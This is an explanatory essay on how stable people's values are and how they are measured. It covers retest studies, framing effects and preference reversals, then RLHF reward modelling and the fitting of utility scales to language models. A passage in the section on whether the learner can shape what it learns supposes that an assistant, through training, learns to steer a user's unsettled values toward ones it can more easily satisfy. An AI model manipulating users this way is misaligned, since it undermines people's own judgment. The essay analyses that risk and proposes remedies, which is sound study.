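Suppose Ruth takes a values test in March and security ranks fourth. She takes it again in October and security ranks first. The change has at least four possible explanations, and what the researcher should do with the two results depends on which one is right.

### Four reasons for a different answer

The difference might be random error. In that case, Ruth cares about security as much as she did in March, but it was always close in importance to the three values ranked above it, and small fluctuations moved it to the top. Averaging the two results would then give a better estimate than either one alone.

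Ruth's values might really have changed. Schwartz mentions emigration and illness among the experiences that can change people's priorities. If her values did change, an average would not describe them either before or after the change, and the researcher should use the October result.

Her answers might depend on her situation. If burglars broke into the flat next door in September, she may put security first for a few months and then return to her old ranking. A change of situation can also alter what an answer means. Schwartz points out that choosing free speech as the most important goal for one's country usually suggests tolerance, but an intolerant member of a fringe group might choose it out of fear of government control.

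Finally, she might have had no view about how security compares with her other values until the test made her form one. Different wording might have led her to a different view.

| Reason | What Ruth's repeated answers would look like |
|---|---|
| Random error | They vary around one order, mostly among values that are close together, and differ as much after a week as after ten years |
| Real change | They differ more as the interval gets longer, and don't go back |
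| Dependence on the situation | They match when her circumstances match, and go back when her circumstances do |
| No view until asked | They vary with the wording and format, even within an hour, but may settle once she has answered a few times |

Two tests seven months apart aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. If Ruth had also taken the test twice in March, a week apart, and got the same results both times, random error would be a poor explanation for the change in October. A second version of the test with different wording would help check whether she had a view at all.

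Real changes should also form a pattern. In Schwartz's theory, security is compatible with conformity and conflicts with the desire for excitement, so if security becomes more important to Ruth, conformity should tend to rise too, and excitement should fall. *The Structure of Value Change* reports this pattern in four studies that followed people over time, with different countries, languages and questionnaires. Independent errors in each value wouldn't produce this pattern, but a temporary scare such as a burglary might, by raising security and conformity and lowering excitement for a month.

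### Retests after weeks and years

The published retest figures for the best-known instruments measure two different things. For Rokeach's rankings, the figure is the correlation between one person's first and second rankings. For the other instruments, it is a correlation across people, which shows whether those who scored higher than others on a value still do so later. This second correlation could be perfect even if everyone's security score had risen by a point.

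| Instrument | Interval | Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's early lists, 12 values each | 7 weeks | 0.65 (median) | One person's two rankings |
| *Study of Values* | 1 month | 0.89 | People's positions on each interest |
| *Study of Values* | 20 years | About 0.50 | People's positions on each interest |
| Schwartz's ten values | 2 years | 0.57 (average) | People's positions on each value |
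| Schwartz's values in four broad groups | 3 years | 0.58 to 0.60 | People's positions on each group |

The figures for Rokeach's lists and the *Study of Values* come from Hollen's 1967 thesis, *The Stability of Values and Value Systems*, which Rokeach supervised. Among 210 students, the median correlation between a student's two rankings, made seven weeks apart, was 0.65 both for end states and for ways of behaving. Individual correlations ranged from −0.34 to 0.97. Hollen calculates that moving all twelve values by three places would give a correlation of 0.62, so the typical student's order changed considerably.

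The top and bottom of the rankings changed much less than the middle. In the list of end states, the value a student had put first typically moved by about half a place, the one in sixth place by 2.5 places, and the one in last place by a third of a place. This is partly because a value at either end has only one neighbour to swap with. But if the students had reordered the list at random, the values at the ends would have moved furthest (by 5.5 places on average, compared with 3 for the sixth). Most students therefore seem to have had a clear idea of what mattered most and least to them, and to have found the values in between nearly equal in importance.

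Hollen expected the rankings to become more stable if each value came with a short explanation, such as "gentle, warm-hearted" for "tender". He tested this with a revised version and another group of students. The explanations made no significant difference to the stability of the end-state rankings, and the ranking of ways of behaving became less stable. This counts against the idea that clearer descriptions make answers more reliable. Hollen also replaced several of the values, so the explanations may not be the only cause, but five of the six ways of behaving that stayed on the list unchanged also became less stable. Perhaps the explanations gave students more to think about without specifying how much of each value was at stake.

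Hollen also asked the students how vague the values seemed, how hard it was to rank them and how uncertain they felt about their rankings. Their answers hardly predicted whose rankings would change. Measurement error was large enough that it could have hidden a real relationship, so Hollen doesn't conclude that people are unaware of their own uncertainty. He considers the lists reliable enough to compare groups but not to correlate individuals' rankings with their other characteristics.

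With the *Study of Values*, we can estimate how much of the instability is due to error and how much to real change. If error were the only cause, the correlation after twenty years would be about the same as after one month. If the error is equally large each time, then

observed correlation = reliability × correlation between the underlying values.

If the reliability is 0.89 and the observed correlation is 0.50, the correlation between the underlying values is about 0.56. So people's interests did change a lot over twenty years, though far from completely. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different people and different editions of the test.

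Hollen describes one series of retests in which people seem more likely to have been forming a view as they answered. Hilton and Korn gave thirty students the same test seven times, a month apart. The average correlation was 0.79 over the first four sessions and 0.93 over the last three. The students may have become clearer about their interests, or they may just have remembered their previous answers.

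The two figures for Schwartz's values come from studies in Italy and New Zealand, summarised in Sociotype's *How Your Values Change Over a Lifetime*. They are hard to interpret without a retest after a short interval. If the correlation for the ten values were 0.60 after a week, the underlying values would have a two-year correlation of 0.95, and nearly all the instability would be measurement error. If it were 0.85 after a week, the underlying two-year correlation would be 0.67, and much of the instability would be real change.

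Changes in a group's average are easier to interpret, because random errors largely cancel out. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues gave Schwartz's revised portrait questionnaire to 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. Power over other people and the protection of nature both became significantly more important to the students. These increases may reflect changes in the students' values or circumstances, but random error is unlikely to explain either one.

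### The same moral choices over ten sessions

Tests that ask people to rank abstract words may exaggerate how unstable their values are. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) used concrete decisions instead, asking people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. People answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the facts about them to make repeated questions harder to recognise.

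Three of the repeated questions had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second would gain 5 years and had none. The other three were meant to divide people. In one of these, the first patient would gain 25 years and had two dependents, while the second would gain 20 and had one, but had waited two years longer and would be able to work 20 more hours a week.

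Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice. The lowest possible score is 50 percent, and someone who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would average about 59 percent.

| | Obvious cases | Cases meant to be controversial |
|---|---|---|
| First study (19 people) | 99.0% to 99.5% | 89.7% to 95.3% |
| Second study (52 people) | 99.0% to 99.6% | 85.8% to 87.9% |

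In the second study, 12 to 14 percent of the answers in controversial cases differed from the person's usual choice. People varied a lot, from perfectly stable to evenly split, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time to each of the six questions. Given this variation, two answers from the same person to the same controversial question would disagree roughly one time in five, which a survey that asks each question once can't detect.

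Close choices changed the most. The researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to years of life, dependents, waiting time and so on, then added the weights to score each patient. In the controversial cases, people's answers were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). We would expect this pattern from random error, though the evidence is slightly circular because the repeated answers were among those used to estimate the weights.

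Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the instability, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (in one case, an average of 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers). The amount of information doesn't explain it either. The patients in the obvious case above differed in five ways, as in the controversial cases, but people's answers were 99 percent stable.

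Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people made decisions. They trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched for 80 percent of pairs, and those of models of two different people matched for 73 percent. Some mismatch was inevitable because each model was trained on only one session's answers. To allow for this, the researchers also trained models on the choices of an imaginary person who always followed a fixed rule, and the predictions of those models matched for 89 percent of pairs.

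They interpret the gap between 80 and 89 percent as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions. But the imaginary person never made a random error, so someone with steady priorities who sometimes wavered over close cases would also produce models that agree less than 89 percent of the time. Asking the same question twice in a session, as the second study did, is a better way to distinguish changing priorities from random error. If Ruth's priorities change from day to day, her two answers on the same day should match more often than answers from different days. If she is only making random errors, the two rates should be the same.

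The study's samples were also small and mostly American, and the answers did not affect who received a kidney. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the second study answered all 600 questions, and those who finished may be more consistent than most. Doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable than those of volunteers in an online survey.

### Values that form under questioning

The kidney questions were at least easy to understand. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein were more concerned about questions that are unfamiliar or complicated. They argued in 1980 (reprinted as *Knowing What You Want*, 1988) that people who don't know what they want still have to answer, and will look for help in the question. Researchers usually assume instead that people have reasonably well-defined values and that careful questioning only brings them out.

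The chapter describes three kinds of error that can result. A confusing question adds random error. A question that hints at the right answer adds systematic error. A question that suggests people should have a clear opinion can make them express a more extreme opinion than they hold. For example, "How many burglaries would the cameras have to prevent for you to accept them?" implies that some number would be enough. Ruth may give a number even if she has never thought of privacy as something to trade for fewer burglaries.

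The way a choice is described can change what a person chooses. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein argue in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* that the risk on a single car trip may be too small to worry a driver, but the risk over a lifetime of driving may be large enough to persuade them to wear a seat belt. If the chance of dying is one in four million per trip, a person who makes 40,000 trips has a lifetime risk of about one in a hundred. A driver might refuse the belt when given the first figure and accept it when given the second, though both describe the same danger. A driver who weighed danger against nuisance consistently would give the same answer both times, because a lifetime of trips also means fastening the belt 40,000 times.

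Kahneman and Tversky (1984) argue that people's willingness to accept an option can also depend on whether a bad outcome looks like a cost or a loss. Ruth might pay $5 for a lottery ticket with a 10 percent chance of winning $100, but turn down a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $95 and a 90 percent chance of losing $5. Both options leave her either $95 richer or $5 poorer, with the same probabilities, but the $5 is the price of a ticket in the first and a loss in the second. If a researcher used her answers to measure her attitude to risk, the result would depend on which version he chose.

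This problem arises in environmental surveys because few people have ever had to decide how much money a wetland is worth to them. Satterfield cites studies in which small changes in wording altered the amounts people offered, or even reversed which of two things they preferred. Some strange answers, however, suggest a firm value rather than a missing one, since a person who offers nothing to protect a forest may be refusing to put a price on it.

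How much wording effects matter for values such as honesty depends on whether people form the values themselves when they are asked, or only more specific preferences. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, takes the second view, that people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values because nobody can know in advance what they want in every situation. Ruth may have cared about honesty all her life and still have no idea how much privacy she would give up to prevent a burglary. On this view, wording effects needn't mean that she has no values. But a ranking of her values may still be unreliable, because she may have to work out the relative importance of honesty and loyalty on the spot.

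A researcher who accepts all this can still try to help people form their preferences well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *Valuing Environmental Resources* that someone who elicits values should work less like an archaeologist, uncovering what is already there, and more like an architect, building an expression of value that people can defend. The interviewer could describe the seat belt decision both ways, point out that Ruth's answers conflict, and let her decide which description reflects what matters to her. Keeney's interviews with Nair worked somewhat like this. For example, Nair reconsidered his ideal level of training.

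A long interview with an expert seems the best available approach for important decisions, but people may endorse a result because a patient expert led them to it. To check for this, two interviewers could question Ruth separately, starting from different descriptions. If she reaches roughly the same trade-offs with both, and still agrees with them a month later, her answers probably reflect her own values more than the interviewers' influence. If she reaches different trade-offs and is happy with each, the researcher should report the range, because her values may not settle the question.

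### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The method of asking can matter even when the wording is clear. Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered the best-known example in 1971. Suppose Ruth can have one of two bets:

- a safe bet, with an 80 percent chance of $10
- a risky bet, with a 20 percent chance of $40

A researcher offers a woman two bets, one safe and one risky, that each pay $8 on average. When she has to choose, she takes the safe bet. The researcher then asks what sure amount would be exactly as good as each bet, and she says $7 for the safe one and $11 for the risky one. This is a preference reversal, because she chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one.

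Taken literally, her answers form a cycle. She values the risky bet at $11 and the safe bet at $7, yet she prefers the safe bet. If she traded at these prices, she would pay $11 for the risky bet, swap it for the safe one and sell that for $7, losing $4.

In the experiments, many more people choose the safe bet but price the risky one higher than do the opposite. If these reversals came only from random mistakes, we might expect both kinds to be equally common. Many psychologists concluded that people have no stable preferences between such bets and construct them differently for each task. Others concluded that either choosing or pricing is biased. A similar gap appears even when people value the risky option only by working through a list of choices between it and various sure amounts. They pick the safe option more often when a choice is presented alone than when the same choice is a row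 in such a list.

O'Donoghue and colleagues question whether the uneven pattern is good evidence for either conclusion. Their tests allow choices and valuations to contain different amounts of random error, and allow people to differ in what they prefer. Suppose everyone slightly prefers the safe bet, but putting a price on a bet is harder than choosing. People choose the safe bet 80 percent of the time and price it higher only 60 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the results are:

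| | Prices the safe bet higher | Prices the risky bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the safe bet | 48% | 32% |
| Chooses the risky bet | 12% | 8% |

Reversals in the usual direction are more common than reversals in the opposite direction (32 percent against 12), even though everyone has the same stable preference.

For one person, the most basic test is whether the bet they choose more than half the time is also the one they price higher more than half the time. A group can fail this test even if each person in it passes. Suppose half the people always choose the safe bet and price it higher 60 percent of the time, while the other half do each 20 percent of the time. The group as a whole chooses the safe bet 60 percent of the time but prices it higher only 40 percent of the time.

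In 70 to 80 percent of the experiments that O'Donoghue and colleagues collected, people favoured the safer option more in choices than in valuations, as the traditional account predicts. Under the researchers' strictest assumptions, stable preferences could not produce the exact percentages observed in 45 percent of the experiments from earlier research and 23 percent of a newer set. After the researchers allowed for chance, these figures fell to 20 and 12 percent. But the test is lenient, because those assumptions still allow half of all possible combinations of percentages.

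The researchers did reject stable preferences in most of the datasets that linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations, but the differences they found there didn't match the traditional account. Choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of these datasets and less cautious in the rest. The direction seemed to depend on the type of question:

- Between a sure amount and a bet with two possible outcomes, people tended to be more cautious when choosing.
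- Between a sure amount and a bet with three possible outcomes, they tended to be more cautious when giving valuations.
- Between two bets with two outcomes each, neither method was consistently more cautious.

So a researcher can't remove the effect of the method with a standard correction. The remaining differences also may not come from preferences people form on the spot. O'Donoghue and colleagues assume that errors are equally likely in either direction, but some newer theories hold that a difficult task can push people's answers one way even if their preferences are stable.

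These experiments involve money and stated probabilities, so the size of the effect may be quite different for moral and political values. A researcher could look for the effect by asking Ruth to vote on cameras that prevent 40, 60 or 80 burglaries a year, and asking her on other days how many prevented burglaries would make the cameras just acceptable. If she usually votes for the cameras at 60 but usually names a figure near 80, the two methods disagree by about 20 burglaries. The researcher would need several answers of each kind, because a single vote and a single figure could easily differ by that much through random error.

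## What can go wrong when a machine learns people's values from their choices?

Companies that train chatbots use the same kind of paired comparison that Thurstone gave his students. A person reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. A computer program turns thousands of these picks into scores, and the company trains its language model, the program that writes the answers, to get high scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. Measurement errors matter more here than in a survey, because the company builds a system that acts on the scores.

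### From choices to a reward model

The scores come from a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to produce a single number for each answer. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so the first answer's score minus the second's is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a person picks the first. Training adjusts the scores to make people's recorded choices more probable, using a penalty that grows as the probability of a choice falls. Suppose Ruth picks answer A over answer B. If the reward model scores A two points higher, it gives her choice a probability of 88 percent, and the penalty is −ln 0.88, or 0.13. If it scores A two points lower, the probability is 12 percent and the penalty is 2.13, so training raises A's score and lowers B's.

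The reward model takes the text of an answer as input, so it can also score answers that nobody has compared. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

This model keeps most of the assumptions behind Thurstone's and Bradley and Terry's scales, including that preferences are transitive and that more consistent choices mean larger differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that it also assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the usual interpretation, in which each choice comes from a randomly drawn rater whose personal bias follows a logistic distribution. The score depends only on the question and the answer, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns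 that raters also respond to their instructions, their culture and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

Training the chatbot assumes that score gains on different questions can be compared, which Thurstone didn't need to assume. Raters only compare answers to the same question, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one question would fit their picks equally well. But training adds up scores across questions, so a two-point gain on a medical question counts as much as two one-point gains on questions about poetry, even though nobody asked the raters to make that comparison.

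### Hesitation mistaken for a small difference

Suppose raters pick the answer they prefer in each of two pairs. In one pair, the better answer corrects a spelling mistake. In the other, it corrects a dangerous dose of a medicine, but the raters aren't doctors and many of them hesitate.

| What the better answer corrects | Share who pick it | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| A spelling mistake | 95% | 2.94 |
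| A dangerous dose | 60% | 0.41 |

By these scores, correcting one spelling mistake is worth more than correcting seven dangerous doses. The raters may care far more about the doses, but they find the spelling easier to judge.

Better-informed raters would only partly solve this. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling mistake and obviously dangerous advice, so the two corrections would look equally important. They also prove that no training method that uses only picks can always find the model people would prefer overall. In the proof, two people agree on the better answer to every question but disagree about which questions matter most. Their picks are identical, so any such method must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them.

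One proposed remedy is to let raters declare a tie. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that set aside some probability for ties. In practice, researchers often discard ties. *ResponseRank* (2025) excludes them from both training and testing, although they made up 26 percent of the judgments in its dataset. Discarding ties can make preferences look stronger than they are. If three raters prefer A, one prefers B and six see a tie, dropping the ties gives A 75 percent and a log-odds lead of 1.10, while splitting them evenly gives A 60 percent and a lead of 0.41.

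*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from including ties, but no real people declared ties in its experiments. Ties also don't solve the problem with the medicine, because both extensions make ties most likely when two answers have similar scores. A rater who declares a tie because she can't judge the dose still pushes the two scores together. She would need a separate "I can't say" option.

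The other remedy is to ask how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected more than 25,000 judgments. These took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer than simple picks. In one test, raters also compared whole models that differed on only three questions. Training on the amounts favoured the model the rater preferred (or liked equally well) in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on picks. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on amounts did so 92 percent of the time and training on picks 33 percent.

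Training a full chatbot gave more modest results. The chatbot gave the preferred answer about as often when trained on the amounts raters said they would pay (51.6 percent) as when trained on their picks (51.1 percent). When each question was weighted by what raters would pay, training on amounts did better, 56.7 percent to 52.8, but it did worse on questions of style. The method is supposed to produce this pattern, although weighting the test by the same kind of judgment used in training makes success easier. The raters also never paid anything, and dividing each person's amounts by their own standard deviation assumes that everyone cares equally strongly overall.

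Graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better" are simpler, but someone has to turn the grades into numbers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) spaces them equally by default, which treats an ordinal scale as an interval one. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids this by asking which of two preferences is stronger. But when a language model supplied those judgments, all the methods tested scored similarly overall on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

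Researchers have also tried to infer how strong a preference is from how quickly a person chooses. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) treats a fast choice as a sign of a strong preference and a slow one as a sign that the options are nearly equal. This could repeat the original error, since Shubatt and Yang found that people are also slow when a trade-off is hard to assess. For example, a rater may spend two minutes on the dose because it is hard to judge, even if they care about it more than anything else in the dataset.

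### Opposite preferences that cancel out

Suppose a user asks whether to give up a job and move home to look after a sick father. Answer A stresses duty to family, and answer B stresses the user's own life. Half the raters pick A 95 percent of the time, and the other half pick B just as often. Each group's choices imply a gap of 2.94, but when the choices are pooled, A's share is 50 percent and the gap is zero, as it would be if no rater had a preference.

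If the first group makes up 60 percent of raters, the pooled share for A is 59 percent and the gap is 0.36. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes how disagreement shows up only as a smaller gap between scores. Even with a small gap, the chatbot may learn to give answer A nearly every time if the penalty for straying from the original model is light, although four in ten raters firmly reject that answer.

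Pooling can even favour the wrong answer by the standard of average strength of preference.

| | Share of raters | Chance of picking A | Strength of preference for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 70% | 80% | 1.39 |
| Second group | 30% | 1% | −4.60 |
| Pooled choices | 100% | 56% | 0.25 |
| Average of the strengths | | | −0.41 |

In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) try to recover that average from anonymous raters who each make a single choice. They use a model from psychology in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one option. People with stronger preferences reach the threshold sooner, so in this example the second group would take about half as long as the first. The paper's formula gives fast choices more weight.

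They proved that the estimate approaches the true average as the data grow, if the model is right, and confirmed this with simulated choices. They also tested it on 98 people who chose between money now and more money later. With 5,000 choices, the preferences estimated from choices and response times had a similarity of about 0.998 to the average of the individual estimates (1 would be a perfect match in direction), compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for choices alone. The gain is small, and they haven't tested the method on ratings of chatbot answers, where response times also depend on how long the answers take to read.

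The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If Ruth's brother is simply less cautious than she is, he will answer faster and his preferences will count for more. Response times therefore don't solve the problem of comparing one person's numbers with another's.

A more direct remedy is to model the groups separately. One method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a reward model for each group and then trains the chatbot to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that this works poorly when the worst-served group is a minority. Their method also learns what the groups have in common, so a small group's scores don't depend only on its own few choices. In the best case, it raised the win rate by 20 percent over MaxMin-RLHF.

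Groups can be hard to find. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that these methods usually need stable, coherent groups, while real users' preferences shift. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) instead proposes learning a few shared directions along which preferences differ, so a chatbot can adapt to each user without assigning anyone to a group. A simpler correction lets raters differ only in how consistently they follow the common scores. That helps with careless raters, but it would treat the second group above as people who make many mistakes.

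After finding the groups, designers must also decide how to handle their disagreement. They could serve the worst-off group, maximise the average or give each user their own answer, and these options can lead to different chatbots. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats this as a moral design choice, and reports that who the raters are and how designers handle disagreement can change a model's behaviour.

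### Reasons the model can't see

An assistant that plans Ruth's weekends could make a different mistake. Over 20 Saturdays, she stays at home on 16 and visits friends on 4. The assistant concludes that she chooses comfort over loyalty 80 percent of the time, a gap of 1.39. But on 15 of the 20 Saturdays, her mother is ill and needs her at home. On the other five, Ruth visits friends four times.

| | Stayed at home | Visited friends | Apparent gap, comfort over loyalty |
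|---|---|---|---|
| Mother ill | 15 | 0 | |
| Mother well | 1 | 4 | −1.39 |
| All Saturdays | 16 | 4 | 1.39 |

The assistant got the order backwards, because most of its evidence for "comfort" reflected her loyalty to her mother. Watching another 200 Saturdays would only make it more confident in the wrong order. Researchers call the missing fact hidden context. It can come from the person's circumstances, as here, or from who the person is, as when raters belong to groups that the model can't identify.

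The obvious remedy is to ask Ruth why she stayed in. Her answer would be more informative than a year of observing her Saturday choices. To avoid bothering her, a system could ask only about choices it predicts badly. However, there seems to be little direct evidence from 2025 or 2026 on whether follow-up questions make reward models more accurate. The reasons people give may also be incomplete or flattering, so it would help to check them against later choices. For example, if Ruth says she stayed in because her mother was ill, she should go out more once her mother recovers.

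### Putting a language model between the person and the numbers

Asking people about their reasons takes time, so some researchers give a language model a description of what a person wants and have it rate that person's preferences numerically. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such ratings agree with one another.

Suppose the model estimates that Ruth would pay at most $400 for a direct flight and $300 for one with a stop. If both flights cost $350, the price of the direct one should have to rise by $100 before she finds them equally good. The researchers asked about both maximum prices and price differences for flights, apartments and hotels, using three descriptions of a traveller or tenant for each. Six language models answered 300 questions 15 times each.

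No model's average answers fitted a single set of dollar values in all nine combinations of setting and description. Five models failed in every combination, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. The best-fitting values typically missed by 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels, although the hotel questions had a different design. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons, and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 12.5 percent.

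Asking the model more often wouldn't fix this, because its answers conflict even when averaged. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better. People's choices between bets can also conflict with the prices they put on those bets. But these conflicts are at least about the person's own preferences, and a language model may add others that the person doesn't have.

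A language model can play a smaller role. In *ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 scored how well possible actions served six values, such as security and fairness, to provide training data for a smaller model, while people rated how important each value was to them. Even then, the designers adjusted people's ratings because they assumed that people avoid extremes, so 0.7 became 0.88 and 0.3 became 0.12. Someone who gave security 0.7 and curiosity 0.3 would be treated as valuing security more than seven times as much as curiosity, instead of a little over twice as much.

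Other systems infer values from what people write. Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people for *Value Faces*. A language model rated how strongly each person expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each conversation, with an option for "no data". The resulting profiles differed between relationships. A program using only these ratings matched new conversations to the right relationship 36.8 percent of the time, compared with 23.0 percent by chance.

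Participants had said beforehand where they thought they showed more of a value. Excluding neutral answers, the direction of the difference the system found matched their answers 71 percent of the time. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the system had found for each person, so agreement would probably be lower for smaller ones.

One participant showed more power and less benevolence in the chat for a group project he led than in the chat for one he didn't. A machine given only one of these chats would rank his values differently depending on which one it was given. The difference needn't mean that his values changed, because leading a project calls for giving instructions. Another participant said that he cared about achievement much more than his chats suggested. Koo and colleagues therefore distinguish the values people demonstrate in a relationship from the values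 they hold. A system trained on behaviour can easily miss this distinction.

The study also had clear cases in which the model lacked context. It took a joke between a participant and his mother literally and gave him a low score for universalism. In another chat, nothing showed the model that threatening religious language referred to a horror film. Several people said they had their most important conversations by phone or in person. Participants could correct such mistakes when they saw the messages behind a score, which is some support for asking people to check what a system infers. But one man found that some results were the opposite of his own answers, read the system's explanations, and decided that he couldn't dispute them. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a correct view because the explanation was fluent.

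### Interviews about values in context

An earlier paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), proposed replacing comparisons of answers with interviews. It defines values as criteria that people use in choosing and that matter to them beyond the choice at hand. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, which is just a practical matter, but wanting one that allows an intimate conversation reflects a value.

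Their method, moral graph elicitation, has two main steps:

1. A chatbot asks a person what should guide the answer to a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the person replies with a slogan, it asks about a meaningful choice they have made themselves and what they paid attention to. It summarises this on a "values card".
2. People see pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. A wiser value is one that makes the other unnecessary there, perhaps because it captures what was really important about it or balances it against something else.

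The result is a network of judgments in which each link applies to a particular situation, so it doesn't need a single score for honesty in every situation. The cards also describe values more exactly than single words do. For "honesty," one card might describe admitting the limits of one's evidence, and another might describe speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89 percent felt well represented, and 89 percent thought the final network was fair, even if others hadn't judged their value the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest without anyone naming those people as experts.

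The interviews deal with hidden context better than bare choices do, because participants explain their reasons. But feeling well represented by a card is weak evidence that it is accurate, since someone could equally approve of a chatbot's more eloquent version of their opinion. "Which is wiser?" is also a paired comparison, so it can produce cycles and pool the answers of groups that disagree. The researchers left training a model on the network for later work, so these results don't show that a chatbot would behave better.

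### Can the learner shape what it learns?

Participants in the interviews said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. If questioning can help form people's values, a machine that asks the questions can influence the answers. This is a general problem, according to an argument from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want.

A person's values may not be fully settled. In 1950, only 36 percent of Americans surveyed agreed that communist journalists should be free to report from the United States. When people were asked first about American journalists in the Soviet Union, 90 percent supported their freedom to report, and 73 percent then supported the same freedom for communist journalists. Many people apparently cared about both press freedom and national security, and the first question affected which one they applied. There may be no fact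 about which answer was their real opinion.

Now suppose Ruth hasn't settled how much comfort and friendship matter to her, and an assistant gets rewarded for satisfying whichever she turns out to prefer. It can provide 90 percent of what she would want in comfort, but only 50 percent of what she would want in friendship. It will score higher if she comes to prefer comfort, and it can make this more likely by asking about her tiring week before her plans. If some questions lead to higher rewards, training will make the assistant ask them more often, even if nobody programmed it to manipulate her.

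When a person has no fixed preference, more accurate measurement can't reveal one. Someone has to choose how to decide what the person values, and that choice also depends on values. For example, people who behave differently when drunk can ask which behaviour shows their true values, but they will probably answer while sober, using their sober values.

Many people's most important values seem to be firm, so that only their minor values are open to influence. But a system used by millions could still change a lot by influencing minor values, and these can become central to people's identity when others attack them. New technologies will also raise questions about which hardly anyone has a settled view.

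Klingefjord and colleagues' work suggests a better reply, that changing someone's values isn't always harmful. They argue that people's values change productively as they face new situations and notice what they had overlooked, and that a system which only averaged current values would prevent this learning. On this view, the designers should ask whether Ruth's new value is wiser than her old one, rather than whether her values changed. But Ruth judges this after the change, when the assistant may already have influenced her judgment. Her judgment would be more convincing if she had approved the method of questioning in advance, and if people who hadn't used the assistant also thought the new value was wiser.

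Designers can also remove the assistant's reason to steer her. They could fix the questions beforehand, put them in random order and give the assistant no reward for answers that are easier to satisfy. In the 1950 survey, a random order would have put support for communist journalists at about 55 percent, and no one could have changed that figure by choosing which question came first. It wouldn't have been anyone's settled opinion, though, and reporting the results for the two orders separately, as 36 and 73 percent, would have been more informative.

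## Do an AI system's choices reveal an ordered set of values?

Researchers can give a language model the same forced choices they give people. A model can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and if each question starts a new conversation, its earlier answers can't affect later ones. Here, saying that a model "prefers" one outcome to another means only that it picks the first more often, whatever the reason.

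### Fitting a scale to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied Thurstone's method to 23 language models, in these steps:

1. They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, physicists discovering a new particle, or AI systems gaining the right to own property.
2. The model sees two outcomes, A and B, and must answer with one letter to say which state of the world it would prefer.
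3. It answers each question 20 times, ten times with the outcomes in each order, and the researchers record how often it picks each one.
4. A program picks the most informative pairs as the answers come in. 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, but by default the program uses only about 9,000.
5. The researchers fit a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own typical level and its own spread, and the variations are uncorrelated.
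6. They use the scores to predict which outcome the model picks more often in pairs they left out of the fitting.

For GPT-4o, the scores predicted 92.0 percent of the held-out choices correctly. Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on a program that answered at random, and its scores predicted only 50.3 percent. GPT-4o was also much more consistent. In an average pair, its more frequent answer made up 90.3 percent of the total, compared with 58.7 percent for the random program. (The random figure is above 50 because twenty coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly.)

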